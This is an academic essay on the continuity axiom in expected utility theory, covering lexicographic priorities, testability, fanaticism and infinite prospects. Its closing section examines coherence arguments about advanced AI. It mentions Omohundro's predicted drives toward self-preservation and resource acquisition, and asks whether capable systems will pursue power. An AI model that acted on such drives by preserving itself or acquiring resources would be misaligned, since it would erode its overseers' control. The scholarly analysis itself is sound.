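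Each of these repairs gives the lower goals more influence, but removes the consistency that protects the (survival, money) agent from money pumps. An agent that considers its lower goals only when its options tie exactly on the higher ones keeps that protection, but hardly ever acts on the lower goals.

Anyone who wants both has to give up strict priority under risk. In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach defend absolutism using ordinary expected utility theory. One way to do this is to make each further headache count for a little less, so that no number of them adds up to a death. For example, n headaches might count for n/(n + 10,000,000) of a death. It would then be wrong to let someone die to prevent any number of headaches, but a 1-in-100-million risk of death would be worth taking to prevent even one. These preferences satisfy Continuity but,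 as Smith observes, have the drawback of giving different people's wellbeing different weight. The ten-millionth person's headache counts for only a quarter as much as the first person's. This is less of a problem when the lower goal is money, since most people already value an extra dollar less the richer they are.

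## Could any behaviour reveal a violation of continuity?

If risks come in steps of some fixed size, an ordinary expected utility maximiser can rank every prospect exactly as the (survival, money) agent does, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching what they choose.

### An ordinary agent with the same ranking

Suppose that every available prospect gives a chance of survival that is a multiple of 1/N, and that its expected money, measured in units of utility, lies between 0 and M. Now take a maximiser with the utility function

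U = W·survival + money, where W > N × M.

If prospect X gives a higher chance of survival than prospect Y, the difference is at least 1/N, which is worth at least W/N to the maximiser. Y can offer at most M more in money, and M is less than W/N, so the maximiser prefers X. If X and Y give the same chance of survival, the maximiser ranks them by money. The (survival, money) agent has the same preferences in both cases.

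With N = 1,000,000 and M = 100, the weight on survival has to exceed 100 million. Let it be 100,000,001. The hardest comparison is between prospects one step apart in survival, where the riskier one has all the money:

- (0.999999, 0) has an expected utility of 99,999,900.999999.
- (0.999998, 100) has an expected utility of 99,999,900.999998.

The maximiser prefers the safer prospect by a millionth of a unit. If W were exactly 100 million, the maximiser would be indifferent, unlike the (survival, money) agent.

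This maximiser still puts a finite monetary value on its life. It would accept a one-in-2-million risk of death for 51 units of money, because avoiding that risk is worth only about 50 units to it. But no such risk is available. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires the available prospects to be closed under mixture, and these are not, because a coin flip between two prospects one step apart would produce a risk halfway between them.

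For any finite set of prospects, even with unequal steps, it is enough for W to exceed the largest difference in money divided by the smallest non-zero difference in survival, the same bound that applied to plans in a finite decision tree. If the agent has more than two goals, one can give the lowest goal a weight of 1 and each higher goal a weight large enough that its smallest non-zero difference outweighs the largest differences in all the lower goals combined.

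By Hausner's theorem, this method works for every agent that satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Independence. So for any finite set of prospects, some expected utility maximiser ranks them as the agent does. If a finite record of choices fits no expected utility maximiser, the agent must have violated one of those three axioms. For example, someone who refuses a one-in-a-thousand risk of death for a prize but accepts a one-in-a-hundred risk for the same prize is inconsistent, but not because they violate Continuity.

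### Why no finite record is enough

Three choices that form a cycle are enough to reveal a violation of transitivity. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2014) show in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* that rules like transitivity, which forbid some finite pattern of observations, capture everything testable in an economic theory.

Given Independence, the first half of Continuity requires the agent to accept at least one risk of C from the endless series 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on. However many of these risks the agent refuses, infinitely many remain that the agent might accept. The claim that someone gives strict priority to avoiding C is much easier to test, since accepting any one of these risks refutes it for the outcomes in question.

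Measurement theorists knew this problem from physical quantities. The Archimedean axiom for length requires that enough copies of any rod, laid end to end, reach at least as far as any other rod. Narens (1974), in *Measurement Without Archimedean Axioms*, points out that nobody can verify such axioms empirically except in trivial cases, and proves that in all interesting cases they don't follow from the other axioms.

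The proof adds infinitely many statements to those other axioms: one copy of rod a is shorter than rod b, two copies are shorter than b, and so on. Any finite part of this list is true of some ordinary pair of rods. By the compactness theorem of logic, if every finite part of a set of statements can be true together, so can the whole set. The other axioms therefore allow b to be longer than any finite number of copies of a. The (survival, money) agent ranks life and money in this way, and each finite part of its ranking also fits some ordinary agent.

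Luce and Suppes's *Representational Measurement Theory* accordingly calls the Archimedean condition "not directly testable", unlike the rule that two rods have the same total length whichever order they are joined in. Köbberling and Wakker's *Preference Foundations for Nonexpected Utility* (2003) cites *Foundations of Measurement* and later work for the finding that the condition adds no empirical implications to the other axioms, or only infinitesimal ones. In their view, the condition "merely reflects the mathematical convention of excluding nonstandard real numbers". The (survival, money) agent could use nonstandard numbers to give money an infinitesimal weight relative to survival, where its imitator uses the ordinary fraction 1/W.

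Köbberling and Wakker are less relaxed about solvability and topological continuity, which can add testable implications when theorists combine them with other axioms. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, gives an example that one can retell with restaurants. A diner cares about food, service and location, and compares restaurants in the same location:

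- Bad food with average service is as good as average food with bad service.
- Good food with bad service is as good as bad food with good service.
- Good food with average service is better than average food with good service.

Suppose the diner gives food and service separate scores and adds them up. If we add the first two equations and cancel the scores for bad food and bad service, we find that the last two restaurants are equally good, which contradicts the third line. So no additive scoring fits these judgements. The judgements are consistent with completeness, transitivity, continuity and the rule that shared features don't affect a ranking when each condition is considered separately. Together, though, the conditions imply additive scores, so the judgements can't satisfy all of them.

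Wakker relies on Adams, Fagot and Robinson's *On the empirical status of axioms in theories of fundamental measurement* (1970) to identify the Archimedean axiom as a part of continuity with no empirical implications, though he also mentions a case, due to Narens, in which an Archimedean axiom does add some. For prospects with known probabilities, the imitation result shows that adding Continuity to Completeness, Transitivity and Independence excludes no finite record that those three axioms together allow. The result gives no such guarantee for theories that replace Independence with a weaker axiom.

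The same point applies to tests of AI systems. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes checking language models' choices against representation theorems, and notes that continuity conditions "have no content for finite collections of options". It also cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues, which tested language models on all four axioms and found widespread violations. But if a model's answers fit no expected utility function, they must conflict with the other three axioms.

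### The shopper who puts bread first

The economist Sydney Afriat published a parallel result in consumer theory in 1967. A shopper's purchases at various prices and incomes reveal that bundle x is at least as good as bundle y if the shopper bought x when y was affordable, or if a chain of such purchases leads from x to y. Consistency then requires that the shopper never buy y when x would have cost less. As Andrews states the theorem, a finite set of purchases meets this requirement if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains it.

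Suppose a shopper gives bread strict priority over wine. Wine costs $1 a glass, and an observer sees the shopper buy bread at $2, $5 and $40 a loaf, spending everything on bread each time. The utility function 41 × loaves + glasses explains all three purchases, because even at $40 a loaf, a dollar spent on bread yields slightly more utility than a dollar spent on wine. If the shopper still buys only bread at $50, changing the 41 to 51 explains all four purchases.

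Afriat's theorem is about quantities of goods rather than probabilities, so it doesn't directly concern von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom. But it also shows that continuity can't be tested, because a finite set of prices has a highest price, just as a finite set of risks has a smallest one.

### Letting the agent name the risk

One way around these results is to offer infinitely many options at once. Suppose someone prefers $200 to $100, and $100 to death. They already have the $100. An experimenter offers to replace it with a gamble that pays $200 but carries a risk of death, and lets them choose any probability of death above zero.

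An expected utility maximiser will give up the $100, because any sufficiently small risk is worth taking. (It has no best choice, since a smaller risk is always better.) The (survival, money) agent keeps the $100. Given its preferences among the three sure outcomes, this single choice rules out every finite value of W.

The experiment works only if the experimenter can produce whatever risk the person names. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, an online post about money pumps, points out that a lottery requires a physical way to generate events with the right probability, and that there may be no way to do this for extremely small probabilities. Its example is a probability of 1 divided by Graham's number, an integer so large that producing this probability by flipping coins would take far more flips than there are atoms in the observable universe.

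Coin flips can easily produce very small probabilities. Forty heads in a row has a chance of less than one in a trillion, and a thousand heads in a row about 1 in 10³⁰¹. But suppose nobody can ever flip more than a thousand coins for a single gamble. The risks that people can create with coins then come in steps of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. With M = 100, a maximiser that gave survival a weight of 2 × 10³⁰³ would agree with the (survival, money) agent about every one of those gambles. The experimenter can't provide a gamble with a smaller risk, so the infinite menu of gambles becomes finite.

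This argument covers only gambles that someone builds on purpose. Everyday actions may differ in risk by much less than any device could produce, as when a driver sets off a fraction of a second later. But such differences can affect a choice only if the agent can detect them, and tiny risks are hard to detect from experience. An observer would have to watch about 3 billion people take a one-in-a-billion risk to have a 95% chance of seeing even one death. An agent can work out smaller probabilities by reasoning, as anyone who knows that a coin is fair can calculate the chance of forty heads in a row. However, an agent with a finite memory can store only finitely many different probabilities, so some finite weight reproduces every comparison it can make.

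A commenter on the post suggested that, for practical purposes, the odds of a cheap lottery ticket are low enough. The author replied that one in a billion might not be low enough for the agent, and that only the agent could decide. For the same reason, an experimenter testing Continuity can't fix in advance a probability at which a refusal would count as a violation.

### No cost, or no rule?

This is convenient for someone who wants only to describe or predict choices. *The Model Theory of Falsification* (2022) reports a similar argument by Itzhak Gilboa about separability, the assumption that a countable list of options is enough to separate all the others. Gilboa suggests that because no observation could falsify separability, it "has no empirical content and therefore does not restrict our theory". If the same is true of Continuity, economists can assume it to simplify the mathematics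 without restricting their theory.

Any finite record of choices that fits an expected utility maximiser also fits an agent who violates Continuity. The second agent could have the same preferences over everything in the record, but also regard some outcome that never came up, such as eternal torture, as so bad that no risk of it is acceptable. If fitting the record lets us assume Continuity, it also lets us assume that Continuity is false, so it gives no reason to think that rationality requires either.

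Critics of the axiom can instead conclude that continuity is not a rule of conduct, because no conduct can break it. A person who violates Transitivity is disposed to make inconsistent choices, and will sometimes make them. But a person with strict priorities can make the same choices as an expected utility maximiser for their whole life, so it's hard to see what advice they have failed to follow.

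Which lesson is right depends on what preferences are. Suppose they are only patterns in the choices a person actually makes. A person makes finitely many choices in a lifetime, so if those choices are consistent with the other three axioms, some finite weight fits them. The (survival, money) agent and its imitator then have the same preferences, described in two ways, and nobody has discontinuous preferences that rationality could forbid. On this view, a modeller can safely assume Continuity, but nobody can be criticised for violating it.

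If preferences also include what the person would choose from gambles that never come up, the weight W has to grow as the set of gambles includes finer steps in probability. With M = 100, W must exceed 100 million for steps of one in a million and 100 billion for steps of one in a billion. Each finite set of gambles has a weight that works, but any given W is too small once the steps are finer than 100/W. So no single imitator shares all the dispositions of the (survival, money) agent.

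This difference can leave traces in behaviour, even though no finite record is conclusive. Imagine an observer who thinks there is a 1% chance that someone gives survival strict priority and a 99% chance that they would risk it at some finite price. The observer expects that among people with a finite price, 10% would refuse a certain prize at a one-in-a-million risk of death, 1% at one in a billion, and 0.1% at one in a trillion. If the person refuses all three gambles, the observer's confidence in strict priority should rise to about 9% after the first refusal, 50% after the second and 91% after the third. A sufficiently large finite weight still fits the record, but the observer has to keep revising it upwards, whereas strict priority predicted every refusal from the start. (A reluctance to gamble near certainty might also explain the refusals, so the observer would need to check for violations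 of Independence.)

If preferences are states of mind that explain choices, evidence other than choices also counts. One can ask people for their reasons, and a single answer, such as "I would never risk my daughter's life for money, whatever the odds", covers infinitely many gambles. One could read a computer program's code to see whether it compares survival first or adds up a weighted total. People may misjudge themselves, but on this view there is a fact about whether someone has strict priorities, even if they never face a choice that would prove it.

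Anyone who calls discontinuous preferences irrational must treat preferences as more than a record of choices, since otherwise there is nobody to criticise. They then can't claim that Continuity is a harmless assumption, because it rules out an attitude that real people could hold. The slogan about rules of conduct no longer settles the question either, because rationality may govern attitudes as well as actions. Someone who holds contradictory beliefs about a distant galaxy, for example, is inconsistent even if the beliefs never affect anything they do. But there is no such contradiction in the attitude of a parent who would accept no risk to a child for any amount of money, and the fact that finite behaviour can't reveal this attitude is no reason to think it mistaken.

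## How does continuity bear on tiny probabilities of enormous value?

Both sides in online arguments about very small probabilities appeal to Continuity. According to *Against being fanatical*, anyone who refuses to let tiny chances of enormous payoffs dominate their decisions has to break basic axioms such as transitivity, continuity and independence. An exchange titled *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* includes nearly the opposite claim, that axioms such as Continuity, or the arguments for them, rule out maximising expected total welfare, which lets such chances dominate. For prospects with only finitely many outcomes, Continuity supports neither side.

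### Fixing the prize and fixing the chance

Continuity is compatible with fanaticism, the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make a gamble with that probability of winning better than the sure good. If A ≻ B ≻ C, the second half of the continuity axiom requires that some chance of getting A, and otherwise C, be too small to be worth giving up B for. Because that chance can depend on how good A is, someone can reject a tiny chance of one prize and still accept the same chance of a much larger one.

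Suppose someone's utility is the number of happy days they will live, with no upper limit. A stranger offers them n happy days with probability p, for a fee worth one happy day. Paying has an expected utility of p·n and keeping the money has a utility of 1, so they accept if p is above 1/n and refuse if it is below. This person therefore refuses any given n if p is small enough, as Continuity requires, but also accepts any given p above zero if n is large enough, as fanaticism requires.

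*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) discusses Pascal's Mugging, a case of this kind by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The stranger promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. The fanatic keeps the money if they think the chance of this is below 1 in 10¹⁸. But the stranger can then promise more, and the fanatic eventually pays unless their confidence falls as fast as the promises grow.

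An agent can combine either attitude to Continuity with either attitude to fanaticism:

| | Fanatical | Not fanatical |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies Continuity | Utility n for n happy days | Utility n/(n + 1) for n happy days |
| Violates Continuity | Lives saved come first, with no limit on their number, and money breaks ties | The (survival, money) agent |

If an agent's utility for n happy days is n/(n + 1), it approaches 1 but never reaches it. One happy day has a utility of 1/2, so the agent won't give up a sure day for a gamble that succeeds less than half the time, whatever the prize. The agent that puts saving lives first will give up any sum of money for any chance of saving a life, which violates Continuity, and will give up any number of lives for a tiny chance of saving enough others. The (survival, money) agent never gives up certain survival for a chance of anything.

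### Infinitely valuable outcomes

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because belief gives them a chance of an infinitely good afterlife. Let A be eternal bliss, B an ordinary life without religion, and C the same life with the inconvenience of religious observance. If bliss is infinitely valuable, ApC is better than B for every p above 0, which is an optimist violation of continuity.

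Appealing to Continuity doesn't refute Pascal. Russell and Isaacs say that a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park, relative to staying at home, if for every n, a 1/n chance of the aquarium (and otherwise home) is better than the park. On this definition, Continuity is just the claim that nothing is infinitely better than anything else. So someone who thinks eternal bliss is infinitely valuable will reject the axiom, and needs some other reason to change their mind.

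One such reason might be that infinite value seems to produce absurd results. If heaven has a utility of ∞, so does a coin flip for heaven, which makes the coin flip as good as certain heaven. Russell and Isaacs attribute this to the numbers used to represent utility. An agent could instead compare the chances of heaven first and consider ordinary goods only to break ties. This agent would prefer certain heaven to the coin flip and still value heaven infinitely more than anything on Earth.

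Infinite value is a further problem for fanatics who want to keep Continuity. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) use "reckless" for roughly what others call fanatical, and argue that recklessness leads to an obsession with infinity. Suppose that eternal bliss is at least as good as every finite payoff. For any finite good x and any positive probability p, recklessness guarantees that there is some finite prize y such that a chance p of y is better than x. Replacing y with eternal bliss can't make the gamble worse, so a chance p of bliss is also better than x. Since this holds for every positive p, the agent violates Continuity.

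A fanatic can therefore keep the axiom only by denying that any outcome is at least as good as every finite one. The agent with utility n/(n + 1) doesn't have to deny this, because it can give eternal bliss a utility of 1. A one-in-a-million chance of bliss then has an expected utility of only one millionth, and Pascal's argument fails if religious observance reduces utility by more than that.

### Infinitely many outcomes

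Unbounded utility causes a similar problem even if every outcome has finite value. As *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't show that agents must maximise expected utility when a lottery has infinitely many outcomes. If we extend the axioms to such lotteries, utility has to be bounded.

To see why, suppose it has no upper limit. Then there are outcomes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. Let S be a prospect that gives the first with probability 1/2, the second with 1/4, the third with 1/8, and so on, like the St. Petersburg game. A shortened version of S that stops after n coin tosses, and gives nothing if none lands heads, has an expected utility of at least n. S is better than each of these shortened versions because it adds prizes and takes nothing away.

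Let B be a sure outcome with a utility of 1,000, and let C be nothing. A one-in-a-million chance of the version that stops after 2 billion tosses has an expected utility of at least 2,000, so a one-in-a-million chance of S is better than B. For any smaller chance, a longer version gives the same result. SpC is therefore better than B for every p above 0, which violates Continuity. A game with ever larger losses leads to a pessimist violation in the same way, so utility needs a lower limit too.

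Someone with unbounded utility could avoid this conclusion by applying Continuity only to finite prospects, but they face a different problem. In Russell and Isaacs's example, Lin values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg game. A stranger offers her $100 plus a ticket based on a different coin in exchange for hers. The trip to make the swap costs $50, which the $100 would more than cover, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she turns down the $116 and goes home $50 poorer.

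The same thing would have happened whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, so Lin was certain to end up worse off than if she had stayed at home. Her preferences among finite prospects satisfy all four axioms, but she violates the version of Independence for infinite mixtures, which Russell and Isaacs call Countable Independence. Her ticket is a mixture of its possible prizes. It is also, trivially, a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself in the same proportions. Since she prefers the ticket to every prize it can pay, Countable Independence implies that she prefers the ticket to itself, which is impossible.

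Russell and Isaacs prove that Countable Independence rules out any endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some baseline. This excludes unbounded real-valued utilities and limits the order that strict priorities can take. An agent may give each day's happiness strict priority over the next day's, forever, but not over the previous day's, because each day would then matter infinitely more than the one before, which would create such a series.

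An older argument by the philosopher James Joyce uses Continuity as a premise, since it assumes that no prospect can have infinite value. Russell and Isaacs reject that premise and attribute its popularity to mathematical convenience. Their own argument neither relies on Continuity nor refutes it. An agent with a bounded utility function satisfies both Continuity and Countable Independence, while someone who ranks three outings by the chance of the aquarium, using the chance of the park only to break ties, satisfies only Countable Independence.

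Russell and Isaacs aren't sure that Countable Independence is a requirement either. Suppose that, for any chance p, Methuselah would prefer a chance p of enough extra years of life to a sure dollar. His preference sounds reasonable, but it violates Countable Independence if no finite lifespan is infinitely better for him than a dollar. They admit that they don't know what to make of this.

### Ignoring small probabilities

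The most direct way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the simplest version of this policy that Kosonen examines, the agent ignores every outcome whose probability is below a threshold and maximises expected utility over the rest. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and the utilities are 10 million for an enormous prize, 1 for a modest prize and 0 for nothing.

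If a probability of exactly one in a million still counts, let A be a one-in-a-million chance of the enormous prize, B the modest prize for certain, and C nothing. A has an expected utility of 10, so A ≻ B ≻ C. But mixing A with any chance of C lowers the prize's probability below the threshold, so the agent treats the mixture as worthless. It therefore prefers B to ApC for every p below 1, which is a pessimist violation.

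The agent could instead ignore a probability of exactly one in a million and count everything above it. This avoids the violation just described, because any chance above the threshold can shrink a little and still count. But as Kosonen shows, it violates mixture continuity. The agent prefers a chance of the enormous prize to the modest prize at every probability above one in a million, but not at the limit of those probabilities, one in a million itself.

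This policy also breaks the Archimedean version of the axiom, though in the opposite direction. Let A be the enormous prize for certain, B the modest prize for certain, and C a chance of exactly one in a million of the enormous prize, which the agent ignores. Again A ≻ B ≻ C. Mixing any chance of A into C raises the total probability of the enormous prize above the threshold, and the gamble is then worth more than 10. So the agent prefers ApC to B for every p above 0, which is an optimist violation.

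Kosonen's remaining case concerns outcomes that the agent ignores under either policy. Consider two prospects:

| State | Probability | D | D− |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion | 1,000,000 | 999,999 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | The rest | 0 | 0 |

The agent ignores state 1, so D and D− have the same expected utility, about 5. But D is at least as good as D− in every state and better in one, so the agent should prefer D according to a principle called statewise dominance. The agent can satisfy this principle by using dominance to break ties. But mixing D with any chance of getting nothing (C), however small, lowers the probability of winning 10, so the agent ranks the mixture below D−. This is another pessimist violation, because the agent prefers D to D− and D− to C, but also prefers D− to DpC for every p below 1.

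An agent that breaks ties this way resembles the (survival, money) agent. It ranks options first by their expected utility from likely outcomes, and considers improbable outcomes only when those expected utilities are equal. It can't avoid this by ignoring the small added chance of getting nothing, because D already yields nothing about half the time.

An exploiter can use the Lexi-Pessimist Pump against an agent with a threshold of, say, one in a million. If the agent's chance of the enormous prize is slightly below that, it will pay a fixed fee worth several units of utility to raise the chance to one in a million. The exploiter will almost certainly keep the fee without having to provide the prize. If the agent also ignores chances of exactly one in a million, the exploiter can sell it a chance just above that instead.

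Kosonen doesn't consider this decisive, because the agent's payment at least buys a higher probability. Expected utility maximisers with unbounded utilities also accept gambles they are almost certain to lose, as in Pascal's Mugging. But they don't pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small change in probability, and it's odd for someone who wanted to ignore tiny probabilities to care so much about tiny differences between them. Kosonen also considers shrinking probabilities just above the threshold, which would lower the price but not necessarily make it small.

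The money pump for Independence is more damaging, because this time the agent gets nothing for its money. As in the case of the driver and the two coins, an agent with a threshold can change its mind once a chance event is settled, so an exploiter can charge it a fee to prevent a swap that it would later accept.

Sticking to a plan would avoid the loss, but Kosonen finds a similar case in which doing so is absurd. The agent would have to choose a gamble with a 49% chance of something terrible and a 51% chance of a barely noticeable benefit over the certainty of nothing happening. Kosonen therefore bases the case against ignoring small probabilities on its violation of Independence. The policy also violates Continuity, but that isn't the main reason to reject it.

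### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas begin with a story that involves only finitely many outcomes, all of finite value. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability of getting them by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket gives you 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹. You die that night.

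Any theory that ranks such prospects must have one of three unattractive features:

- *Recklessness.* Any sure payoff, however good, is worse than a tiny chance of some finite but much larger payoff.
- *Timidity.* Sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- *Non-transitivity.* A is better than B and B is better than C, but A isn't better than C.

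The proof has the same structure as the story. If a theory isn't timid, some larger prize always makes up for a slight fall in probability, so a series of improvements leads from a sure payoff to a prize with as small a probability as we like. By Transitivity, the last prospect is better than the first, which makes the theory reckless.

This argument doesn't rely on continuity, and an agent can accept either of the first two features while satisfying all four axioms, including continuity. One such agent, whose utility is the number of years it lives, makes all 50,000 trades. Another, with utility n/(n + 1) for n years, stops after three trades, with a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years. Winning would then give it a utility of about 0.999001. Every prize has a utility below 1, so none can justify a further 0.1% fall in probability.

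Ignoring small probabilities helps less here than one might expect. An agent that ignores probabilities below one in a million, and otherwise maximises expected years of life, makes 13,808 trades before it stops, which leaves its chance of surviving the night barely above one in a million.

Anyone who defends Continuity by saying that tiny changes in probability shouldn't matter much should be careful, because fanatics make a similar complaint about their opponents. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that those who avoid fanaticism must turn down attractive trade-offs, and must either rank structurally identical pairs of gambles inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. The agent that stops after three trades is timid, but it satisfies Continuity because its expected utility never jumps as probabilities change.

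### Shifting a little probability

In most real decisions, neither option is certain. A vote slightly changes the chance that a candidate wins, and spending on asteroid defence slightly changes the chance that humanity survives. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that people who reject fanaticism should reject it in these cases too. On his view, they should hold that for any two outcomes, however far apart in value, some sure improvement is better than shifting a small enough amount of probability from the worse outcome to the better one.

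Tarsney shows that this general form of anti-fanaticism leads to circular preferences. A version with only four equally likely states illustrates the proof. The numbers are years of happy life. Each trade adds one year in every state, then takes away four years in one of them.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one trade | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
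| After two trades | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| After three trades | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After four trades | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With a million equally likely states, each trade adds a year in every state and takes away a million years in one, a different one each time. Someone who always prefers gaining a sure extra year to avoiding a one-in-a-million loss, however large, prefers the result of each trade to what they had before. Yet after a million trades they are back where they started.

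Besides anti-fanaticism, the argument assumes that any outcome can be made better or worse, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and that preferences aren't circular. It doesn't assume Continuity, Independence or Completeness.

By this argument, bounding utility, the standard way to avoid fanaticism, can't fully satisfy people's intuitions against it. Suppose an agent assigns utility n/(n + 1) to living n years, and will live 10,000 years except for a one-in-a-million risk of getting none. Removing the risk raises its expected utility by about one millionth. Adding a year to both outcomes raises it by only about half a millionth, because an extra year on top of 10,000 adds almost no utility. So the agent would rather remove the one-in-a-million risk than get a sure extra year.

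Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should allow preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical because they leave some prospects unranked. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) develops this into the view that rationality permits a wide range of attitudes to long shots but excludes the most extreme forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. The argument against anti-fanaticism doesn't mention Continuity, but an agent that leaves prospects unranked may have to give up part of it. By Dubra's theorem, if such an agent satisfies Independence in both directions, it must violate either mixture continuity or the stronger Archimedean condition.

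### What people dislike about fanaticism

Dislike of fanaticism does count against some violations of Continuity. An optimist seems fanatical in thinking that one particular prize is worth pursuing at any probability, and so does a pessimist, who will make sacrifices to reduce a risk however small it already is.

But people object to the devil's last ticket because its owner gives up a year of life for a chance of less than 1 in 10²¹, whether or not the owner would have refused an even smaller chance of the same prize. An agent can make that trade without violating Continuity. Likewise, a maximiser that values survival highly enough will pay the same fee to remove a tiny risk as the (survival, money) agent. If that payment is fanatical, it is fanatical for both agents, even though the maximiser satisfies the axiom.

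Extending Continuity to infinite prospects would do more, because it would force utility to be bounded. Even then, the bound could be high enough for an agent to accept all 50,000 trades. Countable Independence also rules out unbounded real-valued utilities, but it does not rule out strict priorities. The example of Lin's wasted trip gives a reason to accept Countable Independence that doesn't depend on disliking fanaticism.

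Disliking fanaticism is therefore a poor reason to accept Continuity as a norm. People who dislike fanaticism think some agents give up too much for small changes in probability, but Continuity doesn't limit how much an agent may give up for any particular change.

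## Do coherence arguments about advanced AI need continuity?

Some researchers use money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave, whether or not that behaviour deserves to be called rational. Their reasoning, which they call the coherence argument, goes roughly like this:

1. An exploiter can lead any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility to a sure loss.
2. A very capable AI system won't accept sure losses, because its developers, or the system itself, will have removed such a weakness.
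3. So a very capable AI system will act as if it maximised expected utility.

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), Omohundro argued that repeated self-improvement leads systems to converge on a design from von Neumann's work. He expected them to develop four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still gives "coherence theorems" as one reason to expect agents to maximise expected utility, with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as its example.

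But that theorem assumes Continuity, and an agent that violates only Continuity can avoid every sure loss in a finite decision tree. So the first step of the argument is false as stated.

### Prices for lives and fruit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, sets out the case at length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. Robert can spend $10,000 on hygiene training that saves 100 lives, $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three, or $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one. If he pays for transplants while turning down dialysis machines, he could have saved more lives with the same money. To avoid such waste, he has to act as if a life had a consistent price. At $500,000 a life, for example, he would buy the training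 and the machine but not the transplant.

But Robert has only one goal. His price reflects what else a dollar could do for that goal, and the (survival, money) agent would price safety equipment the same way if its budget were limited. So his case doesn't show that an agent with two goals must be willing to give up some of either for enough of the other.

For that, Yudkowsky uses an example about trading fruit. Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and an orange, having lost three apples for nothing. Yudkowsky concludes that if no set of relative values fits Alice's trades, she could have had more of some fruit without having less of any other. If a set does fit, one can express the value of every fruit in a single unit and call it utility.

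Now suppose Alice puts oranges strictly first. She would give a million apples for one orange, and wouldn't sell an orange for any number of apples. Any finite list of her trades fits some high enough exchange rate of apples for oranges, but no single rate fits every trade she would be willing to make. Yet if she plans ahead, she never loses fruit for nothing, because she ranks that outcome below what she could have had. She also violates Continuity when her choices involve risk, since she won't accept any chance of losing an orange to gain an apple.

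Yudkowsky's treatment of risk doesn't rule out Alice either. He describes a money pump that takes two cents from someone who makes Allais's choices, but those choices violate Independence, which Alice satisfies. So she is a counterexample to his claim that failing to fit expected utility "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies", meaning strategies that some other available strategy beats.

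Yudkowsky says that his demonstrations aren't proofs, and that his conclusion about AI holds by default and only approximately. For the full argument, he refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. According to this theorem, roughly, any rule for acting on observations either maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities or does worse than a rule that does. Defenders of the essay complain that critics attack von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which the essay never mentions. But Wald's theorem assumes that each outcome's utility is a real number, so it can't show that an agent's values must take that form.

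### The question on the forum

A reader of the essay noticed the gap and asked on an online forum whether any coherence theorem excludes lexicographic preferences. The most direct answer was that none does. The respondent described such preferences as a limiting case of ordinary ones, obtained by dividing the first goal's utility by a, the second's by a², and so on, adding the results, and letting a grow without limit. When a is 1,000, each unit of the first goal counts for as much as 1,000 units of the second. No single value of a reproduces the lexicographic ranking for all prospects.

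Another participant proposed allowing probabilities smaller than any positive real number. If survival is worth infinitely many dollars, an infinitely small risk of death could be worth exactly one dollar, which would restore the point of indifference that Continuity requires. This proposal keeps the axiom's wording but changes its meaning, because the agent still refuses every risk of death that a die or a coin could produce.

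The gap gets little attention elsewhere. For example, *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post that argues at length against Independence, calls the other three axioms, including continuity, "relatively uncontroversial".

### What a ranked list still predicts

If very capable systems satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, Hausner's theorem applies to them even without Continuity. They will maximise a ranked list of expected utilities, with one or more entries. Many of the predictions that people draw from the coherence argument need only this.

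| Prediction | Does it follow without Continuity? |
|---|---|
| The system avoids sure losses | Yes, in finite trees with known probabilities |
| It weighs outcomes by their probabilities | Yes, within each goal |
| It seeks resources that help with its goals | Yes, unless getting them endangers a higher goal |
| Every goal has a price | No |
| One utility function describes all its choices | No |

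The prediction about resources worries people most. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) assumes an expected utility maximiser and values each decision tree by the best lottery the agent could get from it. An agent with a ranked list can use its own ranking to do the same. If extra resources keep its old plans available and add new ones, its best plan can't get worse. This reasoning requires only a complete and transitive ranking.

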